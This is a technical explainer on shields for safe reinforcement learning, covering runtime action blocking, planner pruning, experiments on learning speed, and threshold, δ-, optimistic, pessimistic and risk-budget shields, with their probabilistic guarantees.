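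As soon as the robot enters the corridor, the shield starts to build a small model of the near future, covering every position that other agents could occupy when the robot reaches the crossing and everything that could happen during a fixed number of steps after that. For each available turn, a program computes the lowest collision probability the robot can achieve after taking it. The shield then blocks the turns for which this probability is too high. If another agent commits to a direction while the robot is still in the corridor, the shield can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities and reuse most of the earlier results.

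In the Snake game, each computation took less than a second when the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds in the worst case. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps, and the average exceeded ten seconds at close to 30 steps. In a similar earlier case study, computing a shield in advance took about six hours for 10 steps.

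This speed comes with a weaker guarantee. Even a shield that tolerates no risk will miss dangerous states if the adversary needs more steps to force failure from them than the shield looks ahead. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between neighbouring decision points, but this doesn't guarantee that a safe choice will remain at the next one.

### Missed deadlines and lost states

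The method's computation time has no upper limit, so the agent may reach a decision point before the shield is ready. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict the method to settings where the agent can wait or do something else meanwhile. Waiting must also be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop at a crossing, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot, and a drone that hovers in the wind may drift into a building.

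One way to shield an agent is to keep a trusted backup controller ready. In *model predictive shielding*, a method by Li and colleagues that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield checks before each action whether the backup could steer the system from the resulting state into a set where the system can remain safe. If it could, the agent may take the action; otherwise, the backup takes over. The backup can also take over when the check runs out of time, because the previous check has already shown that the backup can reach such a set from the present state.

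For the car approaching a wall, the backup could be full braking. Since full braking is the best way to avoid the wall, the shield then blocks no action unnecessarily. A worse backup makes the agent more cautious than it needs to be. If the backup brakes at only 4 m/s² against a push of 2 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 100 metres to stop instead of 33.3.

A system may also be outside $W$, perhaps because it started there or because the model was wrong. The list of allowed actions is then empty, so the designer needs a fallback. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the least risk. For the drone in cell 4A, the safety game can't show whether flying north or east is better, because the worst wind causes a collision after either one. But if the chance of a gust is 5 per cent, flying north has a 5 per cent chance of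 causing an immediate collision and flying east is certain to cause one, so the fallback should choose north. This doesn't guarantee safety, but the shield can take over again if the drone gets back into $W$.

The shield construction published by Alshiekh and colleagues also needs an explicit fallback, because the shield allows every action once an observation contradicts the environment model. The safety game used to compute the shield counts that contradiction as a win and stays in the winning state forever. A single faulty reading from a water-level sensor could disable the shield unless the designer adds a rule that resets the shield or switches to a safe mode.

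### Pruning a planner's search tree

A planner evaluates possible futures before it acts, so it can also use a shield inside its calculations. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a common planning method, grows a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and outcomes. It repeatedly follows a path down the tree, adds a new node, estimates that node's value from random continuations, and updates the averages along the path. At a node $p$, it usually picks the action with the largest

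$$\mathrm{value}(p,a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathrm{count}(p)}{\mathrm{count}(p,a)}}.$$

The first term is the average result of $a$ so far. The second is large for actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $C$ sets its weight.

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs*, restrict this choice to safe actions. Looking $m$ steps ahead, they keep an action only if

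$$\forall s_1\ \exists a_1\ \forall s_2\ \exists a_2 \ldots \forall s_m:\ \text{none of } s_1,\ldots,s_m \text{ is unsafe},$$

where each $s_i$ ranges over the possible outcomes of the previous action. This is the backward search for a safety game written as a single formula and cut off after $m$ steps. A program called a solver can check the formula for one node at a time, without listing the states of the whole game. If a shield already exists, the planner can use its list of allowed actions instead.

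A shield should remove whole actions rather than only their bad outcomes. Suppose moving left leads to death or to a reward of 10 with equal probability, while moving right always gives 5. If the planner discarded the futures that end in death, left would appear to be worth 10 and the planner would choose it. Removing the action "left" avoids this mistake. The remaining actions keep all their outcomes, so the outcome probabilities and the actions' values don't change.

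Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that pruning preserves the usual convergence guarantee. After $n$ iterations, the expected error in the value of the current state is at most of order $(\ln n)/n$, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to zero. The proof assumes that some optimal plan uses only the actions left after pruning, which a designer can ensure by making the penalty for failure large enough. Without this assumption, the search converges to the best plan in the pruned tree, which may earn less reward than the best plan overall.

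The method was tested on Pac-Man, where the player must eat food pills and avoid ghosts. The smaller of the two mazes has about $10^{16}$ reachable states. The planner looked ten steps ahead for reward but only three for safety. If no action was safe for three steps, as can happen when several ghosts surround Pac-Man, the planner pruned no actions.

In the small maze with four randomly moving ghosts, the ordinary planner won 17 of 100 games and the planner with pruning won 25, a difference that could be due to chance with so few games. A separate change, making the random continuations avoid ghosts, raised the wins to 71. This change discards bad outcomes, but the convergence proof still holds because the continuations provide only a first estimate, which the search later refines. With both changes, the planner won 85 games. It took about three times as long as the ordinary planner, which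 won only 26 games when given the same time. It lost the other 15 because a path that is free of ghosts for three steps can still lead into a trap.

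## Does a shield help or hinder learning?

In most published experiments, agents with a shield learned at least as fast as agents without one, and often faster. Alshiekh and colleagues ran the first such tests for reinforcement learning, in five small simulated environments:

| Environment | What the shield prevents | Time to build the shield | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row | 2 s | Tended to be faster |
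| Robot in a 15×9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Tended to be faster |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | 2 s | Faster |
| Atari game Seaquest | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early | Not reported | No change in score |
| Hot-water tank | Running dry, overflowing, or switching the valve too soon | Under 1 s | Same quality of policy, reached much sooner |

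In both grids, the robot received a reward for visiting coloured regions in a fixed order and a penalty for breaking a safety rule. In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded robot with the ordinary penalty reached the maximum reward, but one with an especially large penalty never did, so punishing failure more heavily was a poor substitute for a shield. In the 15×9 grid, only one robot found the best path. It submitted three ranked actions at each step and received no penalty when the shield overruled it. Shielded robots that submitted a single action or were penalised when overruled learned a worse path.

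The unshielded car was still crashing when its test ended, while the shielded car never crashed. Its very simple shield used only information about which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and must avoid or destroy objects. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent obeyed both rules but scored no better than without the shield, probably because the shield did nothing about the objects and the agent still had to learn most of the game by itself.

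### Two later tests with an opponent

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a test in which a drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building or a second drone. The shield was built from a model in which the second drone was actively trying to cause a collision. The learning agent received a reward for a delivery, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. The shielded agent reached that level of reward in a fraction of the time and never collided.

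Pranger and Könighofer ran a similar test in 2026 with MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds for studying safety. An agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an opponent. The opponent followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield was built to guard against the worst moves it could make. Over five runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively, so it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low.

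The other test used slippery tiles beside lava, where the agent had a 10 per cent chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tilt of the tile. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for falling into the lava. One shield allowed only actions after which the agent could keep its risk of ever falling in to 1 per cent, and another set the limit at 0.1 per cent. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also came to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training, which a designer who looked only at its reward could have missed.

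### Why shielded agents often learn faster

A shield can help an agent learn, because an agent that keeps dying partway along a path learns little about the end of it. Suppose the path to a goal runs for 20 steps along a cliff, and at each step the agent has a 10 per cent chance of making a random exploratory move that takes it over the edge. Only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, of its attempts reach the goal. If a shield removes the fatal moves and the agent otherwise stays on the path, every attempt reaches the goal, and the agent receives the reward about eight times as often. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore predicts that the benefit is greatest when rewards are rare.

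Part of the gap in reward exists before any learning, though, because even an untrained agent avoids the penalties for crashing if it has a shield. To show that a shielded agent learns faster, an experiment has to compare how soon the agents reach good performance, as the drone and water tank tests did.

Some of the gain in the grid worlds may also come from the extra updates a robot can make after an unsafe proposal. A robot that submits three actions can make more of these updates, which could explain some of its advantage.

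The shielded agent also starts with more knowledge. The hard part of the drone test was avoiding the second drone, and the shield did that for the agent. The unshielded agent had to learn by trial and error what the designer had already put into the shield's model. These experiments therefore show that a correct model helps a learner, but not that a shield is the best way to use it. No unshielded agent received the same information in another form, for example by practising on the model first.

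### How a shield can slow learning down

An agent can learn from unsafe states. If it uses a neural network, it may learn something about all walls by crashing into one, but a shield removes such examples. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a restrictive shield can make it harder for an agent to generalise and to find the best policy.

A post-shield can also hide useful differences between the agent's proposals. Many post-shields for continuous actions use *projection*, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. In the earlier example, the car is 40 metres from a wall and its filter requires it to brake at 6 m/s² or harder. The agent might propose to accelerate at 3 m/s², to coast, or to brake at 5 m/s². In all three cases the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the agent receives the same reward, so it can't learn that the third proposal was much closer to a safe action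 than the first.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this problem *action aliasing*. How much harm it does depends on where the designer puts the projection. If the projection is the last layer of the agent's neural network, the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. For the car, the executed action would not change, so the calculation gives no information about which way to adjust the policy. If the projection counts as part of the environment, a second network, the *critic*, learns from experience how much reward each proposal leads to. The critic has to learn that all three proposals are equally good, but its estimates are approximate, so aliasing affects the policy less directly. In the paper's experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part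 of the agent's network.

A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. The three proposals are 9, 6 and 1 m/s² away from the required braking, so the third now receives the smallest penalty. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often gave better results than a constant penalty or no penalty, and later experiments on a real quadrotor that confirmed this. With suitable remedies, the first design could match or outperform the second.

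### Masking, replacement and projection compared

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of shield on two simulated tasks: balancing an upside-down pendulum, and holding a quadrotor steady while it moved in a vertical plane under random disturbances. A pre-shield *masked* unsafe actions. One post-shield used projection, and another used *replacement*, which exchanged an unsafe action for a random safe one. All three used the same controlled-invariant set. The comparison covered five versions of common learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration.

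On the quadrotor task, the shielded agents never left the safe set during training, but the unshielded agents left it even after their performance had settled. Averaged over the five algorithms, agents trained with replacement earned more reward than those trained with masking or projection and relied on the shield least. Adding a penalty whenever a post-shield changed an action gave the best results. With this penalty, agents trained with replacement or projection earned more reward than the average unshielded agent and needed fewer corrections.

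Krasowski and colleagues noticed that projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, often takes the system to the edge of the safe set, where few actions are safe at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent may have almost no choice left. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback.

Masking is easy when an agent chooses from a short list of actions, but harder when actions are continuous. The version in this comparison rescaled the full range of actions to fit into a safe range with the same centre. Suppose steering commands run from $-1$ to $1$ and only those from $-0.4$ to $0.4$ are safe. A command of $0.5$ then becomes $0.2$. If the safe range is instead $-0.4$ to $1$, the method still allows only $-0.4$ to $0.4$ because the centre must stay at zero, which discards 43 per cent of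 the safe range. This kind of masking worked well for the pendulum but gave mixed results for the quadrotor.

The comparison also qualifies the advice to credit the reward to the action the shield carried out. Doing so helped agents trained with projection but harmed those trained with replacement. The harm was clear with Proximal Policy Optimization, which is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. A randomly chosen replacement may be an action that this policy would almost never take. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from actions their own policy didn't choose, such as Q-learning.

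Other studies don't give a consistent ranking. Among those that Krasowski and colleagues review, one on adaptive cruise control found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another driving study, an agent using masking reached its goal less often than one using projection, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from. Masking seems a sensible first choice when the agent has a short list of actions. For continuous actions, a backup controller combined with a penalty seems reasonable, since it is simple and was among the best methods in this comparison.

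### What happens without the shield

In the Snake experiment, agents that had trained behind a shield won fewer games without it than the agent that had never had one. Alshiekh and colleagues didn't test any agent with its shield switched off after training.

How often a shield still intervenes after training is indirect evidence of how it affected learning. In 30 test episodes with the trained pendulum controllers of Krasowski and colleagues, the share of actions that the shield changed rounded to zero for most combinations of algorithm and shield, so these controllers had largely learned to stay safe by themselves. One exception was a version of Proximal Policy Optimization that chose from a list of discrete actions, was trained with projection and learned only from the executed actions. The shield still changed 28 per cent of its actions on average. This is plausible because the training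 data contained no sign that the shield had rejected the agent's proposals.

A low intervention rate is a poor reason to remove a shield. A controller that needs a correction in one episode out of ten has a 4 per cent chance of getting through 30 episodes without one, so a shield that never intervenes in 30 episodes may still be needed.

### Do these results carry over to real systems?

We can infer little about real systems from the absence of failures in these experiments. If the model is correct and the shield tolerates no risk, the proofs already imply that no failure can occur, so an experiment mainly checks that the software works. The models in these tests were unusually accurate. Alshiekh and colleagues gave the shields for their grid worlds a precise model of the environment. MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model from the environment's definition, so the two match. In Seaquest,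 the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would depend on sensors that can be wrong.

Krasowski and colleagues are more optimistic about their results. They point out that engineers often describe a complicated machine with a simple model plus a bounded disturbance, the kind of model they tested. Engineers can then check that the model covers all the behaviour they have recorded from the machine. This is a good argument that the same shields can be built for some real machines. But recordings can't show that the machine will never do anything new, and increasing the disturbance bound to allow for new behaviour makes the safe set smaller. A shield with a very cautious model might block so much exploration that the agent learns more slowly than it would without a shield. The experiments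 don't show how cautious the model would have to be for that to happen.

The size of the environments is another limitation. TempestPy, the tool that Pranger and Könighofer released with MiniGridSafe, lets users add a shield to standard Python training software with a few lines of code. It calculates the risk of every action in every state before training starts. Because it stores the states individually, it works only for small state spaces. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees, but few dealt with complicated systems with many coordinates, and real-world applications were limited.

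The evidence that shields speed up learning is therefore strongest for tasks where avoiding failure is a large part of the difficulty and an accurate model is available. It is reasonable to expect some benefit in real systems of this kind, because an agent that crashes less often can spend more of its training on the task, whether or not its world is a grid. But these tests don't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere, because each covered only a few tasks, and the drone and MiniGridSafe results are averages of five runs.

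## What can a shield promise when every action carries some risk?

Suppose a drone's motor has a one in 10,000 chance of failing at every step, whatever the drone does. In a safety game, the adversary can choose this failure on the first step, so the safe set contains no state in which the drone is flying. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem with sensors and actuators, where assuming they never fail is too optimistic and assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful.

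Even where a safe set exists, staying inside it can leave an agent almost no freedom. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a shield that tolerates no risk in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The agent pursued reward and ignored safety, and without a shield it had a 12.5 per cent chance of falling into the pit. The shield removed that risk but allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices.

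### The lowest achievable risk

Instead of sorting states into safe and dangerous ones, we can give each state $s$ a number $\rho(s)$, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from $s$. In an MDP with known probabilities, this number satisfies

$$\rho(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\ \min_a \rho(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad\text{where}\quad \rho(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho(s').$$

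The number $\rho(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ once and acting as safely as possible afterwards. The equation has the same structure as the backward search, but it averages over the possible outcomes instead of taking the worst one. In a finite MDP, $\rho(s)$ is zero exactly for the states in the safe set.

For the drone among the buildings, let the chance of a gust be 5 per cent, and suppose that we already know the lowest risk to be 0 in cell 3B and 1 per cent in cell 4B. The better action in 4A is north, which leads to 4B unless there is a gust, so

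$$\rho(4A) = 0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0595.$$

From 3A, flying east leads to 4A in calm air and to 4B in a gust, so the risk is $0.95 \times 0.0595 + 0.05 \times 0.01$, or about 5.7 per cent. Flying north leads to 3B or 4B, and the risk is only $0.05 \times 0.01$, or 0.05 per cent. 3A would count as dangerous in the safety game because neither action rules out a collision, even though flying east is over a hundred times as risky as flying north.

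The equation can have more than one solution. For a parked drone that can only stay parked, it reduces to $\rho(s) = \rho(s)$, which is true of any number. The correct solution is the smallest one. *Value iteration* finds it by starting with 0 for every state that is not unsafe and applying the equation repeatedly. After $h$ rounds, each number is the lowest achievable risk of failure *within the next $h$ steps*. These numbers can only rise, so stopping early makes states look safer than they are. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) therefore uses newer versions of value iteration that also produce an upper bound. A guarantee needs the upper bound, because a shield that relied on an underestimate could allow too much risk.

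### Finite horizons

If the drone with the unreliable motor flies for ever, it will crash with probability 1. Every state in the air then has $\rho(s) = 1$, and the numbers no longer help to choose between actions. For this reason, designers often count only failures within a *horizon* of $h$ steps. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests the length of the mission, the expected life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure needs. The recursion becomes

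$$\rho_h(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho_{h-1}(s'),$$

with $\rho_h(s) = 1$ for unsafe states and $\rho_0(s) = 0$ for all others. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. The motor now contributes a risk of 0.2 per cent over 20 steps and 9.5 per cent over 1,000.

A shield's horizon can shrink as the mission nears its end, or it can move with the agent. With a moving horizon of 20 steps, the shield never assesses a 1,000-step flight as a whole. If the task ends by itself, for example when the drone lands, the shield needs no horizon.

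### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

The shields in the lava test were *threshold shields*, which allow an action if the lowest risk achievable after it is at most $\varepsilon$. Jansen and colleagues proposed a relative rule in 2020, the *δ-shield*. As Heck and colleagues define it, the shield allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot \rho(s,a) \leq \rho(s),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With $\delta = 1$, only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield allows everything. The relative rule adapts to states where some risk is unavoidable, but wherever the lowest risk is zero it forbids every risky action for any positive $\delta$. An *additive* version avoids this by limiting the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio.

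Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run. In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a drone passes two buildings and then lands. At each building it can take a shortcut, with a 10 per cent chance of a crash, or a detour without risk. The landing carries an unavoidable risk of 10 per cent. The total risk is therefore

- 10 per cent with two detours,
- $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1$, or 19 per cent, with one shortcut,
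- $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27.1 per cent, with two shortcuts.

Suppose the designer accepts a 20 per cent risk. At the first building, a threshold shield with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ allows the shortcut, because the drone could still take the detour at the second building and keep the risk to 19 per cent. If the drone survives, the same calculation applies at the second building, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ also allows both shortcuts, since 19 per cent is less than twice 10 per cent. Under either shield, a drone that takes both shortcuts exceeds the 20 per cent limit.

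The gap widens with more steps. If an agent can take a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps, and could always act without risk afterwards, a shield with a 1 per cent threshold allows the risk every time. An agent that takes it at every step fails with a probability of 63 per cent.

The general relationship is simple for a task that ends after at most $n$ steps. After each action, the expected value of $\rho$ in the next state is $\rho(s,a)$, and at the end of the run $\rho$ is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 if it has not. Adding up the changes gives

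$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \rho(s_0) + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s_k,a_k) - \rho(s_k)\big].$$

Each term is the extra risk that the agent takes at one step compared with the safest action. For the two shortcuts, the terms are 0.09 and $0.9 \times 0.09 = 0.081$. Adding them to the unavoidable risk of 0.1 gives a total of 0.271. A threshold shield keeps each term below $\varepsilon$, so the total can grow to $\rho(s_0) + n\varepsilon$. A designer could therefore guarantee an acceptable total by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. For a 20-step flight with an acceptable total of 5 per cent and no unavoidable risk, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.25 per cent. But that shield would also forbid a single 1 per cent risk on an otherwise harmless flight.

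*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the problem but still favors judging each action by itself. A shield that tracks earlier risks forbids actions because of dangers the agent has already survived, and it tends to be conservative and hard to compute. Judging each action by itself is reasonable if the designer mainly wants to keep the agent out of states with a high risk of failure, but it doesn't support a guarantee about the whole flight.

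The article's second drone experiment shows that a threshold can be useful without such a promise. A drone had to deliver a package among buildings, and in each cell the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing it in that cell's wind direction. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With a threshold of 0, the drone flew all the way round the building and earned less reward. With 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further away from them. These two agents learned faster and earned more than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training.

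A move that one gust would turn into a collision carries a risk of at least 5 per cent. The shield with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ therefore always forbids it, while the shield with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows it if the drone can avoid all further risk over the horizon. Since the drone could make such a move more than once, neither threshold is an upper limit on the collision rate per flight.

### No shield can use the whole allowance for every agent

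A shield with a memory could add up the risks that an agent has taken and intervene when the total reaches the limit. In the drone example, it would allow one shortcut and forbid the other. Heck and colleagues prove that this cannot work perfectly in general. Let $\nu$ be the highest acceptable probability of failure for a whole run, and consider two requirements:

- *Safety*: whatever agent the shield controls, the probability of failure is at most $\nu$.
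- *Permissiveness*: if an agent would meet the limit without the shield, the shield never changes its choices.

The maximally permissive shield from the safety game satisfies both when the limit is zero, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield satisfies both.

Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is $\nu = 0.5$, and a coin toss sends a robot into the left or the right room. Each room has a harmless exit and a fatal one. The five states are the start, the two rooms, "destroyed" and "unharmed". A robot that would take the fatal exit in exactly one of the rooms fails with probability 0.5, which meets the limit, while one that would take it in both always fails.

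Suppose a shield satisfies both requirements and is connected to the robot that would use both fatal exits. To satisfy safety, the shield must change the robot's choice in at least one room, say the left. Now suppose the same shield is connected to a robot that would use the fatal exit on the left and the harmless exit on the right. When this robot enters the left room, the shield has the same information as before, that the coin came up left and the robot has chosen the fatal exit, so it must change the choice again. But this robot meets the limit without help, so the shield violates permissiveness. If the shield intervenes in the right room instead, the same argument applies with the rooms exchanged.

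Overruling the robot only some of the time does not help, because any change to an acceptable agent's choice violates permissiveness. Better records of the past don't help either, because the two robots have identical pasts and differ only in what they would have done in the room they did not enter.

We can adapt the example to any other limit by changing the first step. For a limit of 10 per cent, suppose the robot enters each room with probability 5 per cent, is destroyed at once with probability 5 per cent, and otherwise escapes unharmed. Using one fatal exit then brings the total risk to exactly 10 per cent, and using both brings it to 15 per cent. With a limit of zero, the conflict disappears because a fatal exit is unacceptable in either room, regardless of what the robot would do in the other.

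### Assumptions about the branches that did not happen

A shield cannot observe the other branches, so its designer has to assume something about them. Heck and colleagues study the two extreme assumptions and a compromise between them.

Their *optimistic shield* assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that did not occur. It adds up the extra risks along the observed path, and allows an action if

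$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(\rho(s_k,a_k) - \rho(s_k)\big) \leq \nu - \rho(s_0).$$

Here $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, and $\Pr(h_k)$ is its probability given the agent's choices. The terms above are those in the earlier sum for the total risk that come from the path that occurred. If the agent chooses at random between actions, $\rho(s_k,a_k)$ is the average over its choices.

In the left room, the fatal exit adds $0.5 \times 1$ to the risk, which exactly reaches the limit of 0.5, so the shield allows it. The shield also allows the fatal exit in the right room, because in each case it assumes that the robot would have left the other room safely. The optimistic shield never interferes with an agent that meets the limit, but it does not guarantee that the limit is met. It guarantees only that the choices on the observed path could belong to an agent that meets the limit.

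The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous possible behaviour on all other branches. Let $\sigma(s)$ be the highest risk that any policy can cause from $s$, and let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the same after action $a$. The shield allows an action if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(\sigma(s_k) - \sigma(s_k,a_k)\big) \geq \sigma(s_0) - \nu.$$

The sum measures how much the agent's choices have already reduced the risk compared with the worst policy. Until the reduction is large enough, the shield permits only the safest actions. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but it forbids both fatal exits and so uses none of the permitted 50 per cent.

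The drone with two shortcuts shows that the pessimistic shield can sometimes allow risks. The worst policy crashes with a probability of 27.1 per cent, and the limit is 20. A detour at the first building reduces the risk to 19 per cent, and the pessimistic shield then permits the shortcut at the second. The optimistic shield permits the first shortcut, which uses 9 of the 10 percentage points available above the unavoidable risk, and forbids the second. If the drone doesn't choose at random, even the optimistic shield keeps the risk within the limit, because each action has only one outcome apart from a crash, so there is no other branch about which the shield's assumption could be wrong.

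The compromise is a *saturated* shield, which keeps every agent within the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking that limit. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the fatal exit only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Mixed versions let the robot use the left exit with probability up to $p$ and the right one with probability up to $1-p$. None of these shields allows everything that another allows, so none is best. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield, but the general proof doesn't show how to compute one.

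The *offline* construction builds a shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of an agent's past choices. For each choice and the history that led to it, a program calculates the highest failure probability any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. If this probability is at most $\nu$, the shield allows the choice from then on. The order of the log affects which choices the shield allows. If the fatal exit on the left comes first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the one on the right.

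The *online* construction collects the log during operation but updates the shield only between runs. Updating it in the middle of a run would be unsafe, even though each version of the shield keeps the risk within the limit. Suppose the robot enters the left room and chooses the fatal exit. An immediate update would allow this, because a shield that allows only this fatal exit has a risk of 0.5. If the coin had sent the robot to the right room, the same procedure would have allowed the fatal exit there, so the robot would fail every time. The shield must therefore fix its decision for both rooms before the coin toss.

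### How much freedom the new shields recover

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in the corridor, on two drone delivery maps, and in a power-management problem where a device tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The table gives the results for the agents that ignored safety. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged over the first 50 steps.

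| Environment and limit | Risk without a shield | Zero-risk shield | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, 1% | 47.9% | 77.1% allowed | 47.9% risk, 100% allowed | 1.0% risk, 79.2% allowed |
| Power management, 20% | 47.9% | 77.1% allowed | 47.9% risk, 100% allowed | 9.7% risk, 90.8% allowed |
| Corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 2.0% allowed | 12.5% risk, 73.5% allowed | 12.5% risk, 96.8% allowed |
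| Smaller drone map, 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% allowed | 24.0% risk, 100% allowed | 20.0% risk, 65.6% allowed |
| Larger drone map, 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% allowed | 13.9% risk, 91.5% allowed | 20.0% risk, 74.3% allowed |

In the power-management problem, the additive δ-shield allowed every choice and left the risk at 47.9 per cent, even with a limit of 1 per cent. The online shield kept the risk at 1.0 per cent and allowed 79.0 per cent of the choices. Comparing these risks overstates the difference, because the δ-shield's is an exact calculation and the online shield's comes from simulated runs of 50 steps. The optimistic shield also allowed every choice, but its simulated risk was only 16.5 per cent. The offline shield is a fairer comparison because its risk of 1.0 per cent is also an exact calculation.

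On the larger drone map, the δ-shield allowed more actions than the offline shield, with less risk. Rules without a guarantee can therefore work well, but a designer has to calculate the resulting risk for each agent to know whether they do. The original, multiplicative δ-shield was no better than the zero-risk shield in any of these tests, because every environment had a policy without risk. The pessimistic shield also allowed hardly more than the zero-risk shield.

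The constructed shields depend on the same histories recurring. On the smaller drone map, with the limit at 20 per cent and a log of a million steps, the offline shield allowed an agent that acted at random 72.2 per cent of its choices, the same as the zero-risk shield. This is probably because such an agent seldom repeats a long history. A *memoryless* version, whose decisions depend only on the current state and the agent's choice there, allowed 81.2 per cent at a risk of 2.7 per cent. It can apply one decision to every visit to a state. But in many of the other tests it allowed much less than the offline shield, because it could not take past risks into account.

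The computation was manageable. The online shield made at least 700 decisions per second, including simulation time, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes. But the environments had between 15 and about 87,000 states, so these figures are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Letting the agent divide the risk

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues asks the agent to decide in advance how it will divide the permitted risk between the branches. The agent has a *risk budget* $q$, the probability of failure that it may still use, and starts with $q = \nu$. At each step it chooses an action $a$ and also assigns a budget $q'(s')$ to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

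$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,q'(s') \leq q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \geq \bar\rho(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk $\rho$. The left condition prevents the agent from assigning more risk than its current budget allows. The right condition ensures that the budget in the next state is large enough for the risk the agent cannot avoid there.

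This keeps the probability of failure within the limit $\nu$. The expected budget never rises from one step to the next, so it is always at most $\nu$. Since $\bar\rho = 1$ in an unsafe state, an agent can reach one only with a budget of 1. The probability that the agent has failed by any given step is therefore at most its expected budget at that step. The agent also always has a permitted choice, provided $\bar\rho(s_0) \leq \nu$ and every state has an action that does not raise $\bar\rho$ in expectation. The algorithms that compute the bound ensure the second condition.

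With a budget of 0.2, the drone can take the first shortcut only if $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,q' \leq 0.2$, where $q'$ is its budget at the second building. Then $q'$ is at most 0.111, so the shield blocks the second shortcut, which requires 0.19. If the drone takes the detour first, it keeps its budget of 0.2 and can use the second shortcut.

In the two-room example, the robot has to divide its budget between the rooms before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, the reverse, or any other pair with an average of at most 0.5. If it assigns 1 to the left room, it may use the fatal exit there, but it cannot also assign 1 to the right room.

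In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) extend the method to probabilities known only within ranges. They claim that their shield allows only policies that meet the limit, and that it allows all of them. This sounds like the combination that Heck and colleagues prove impossible.

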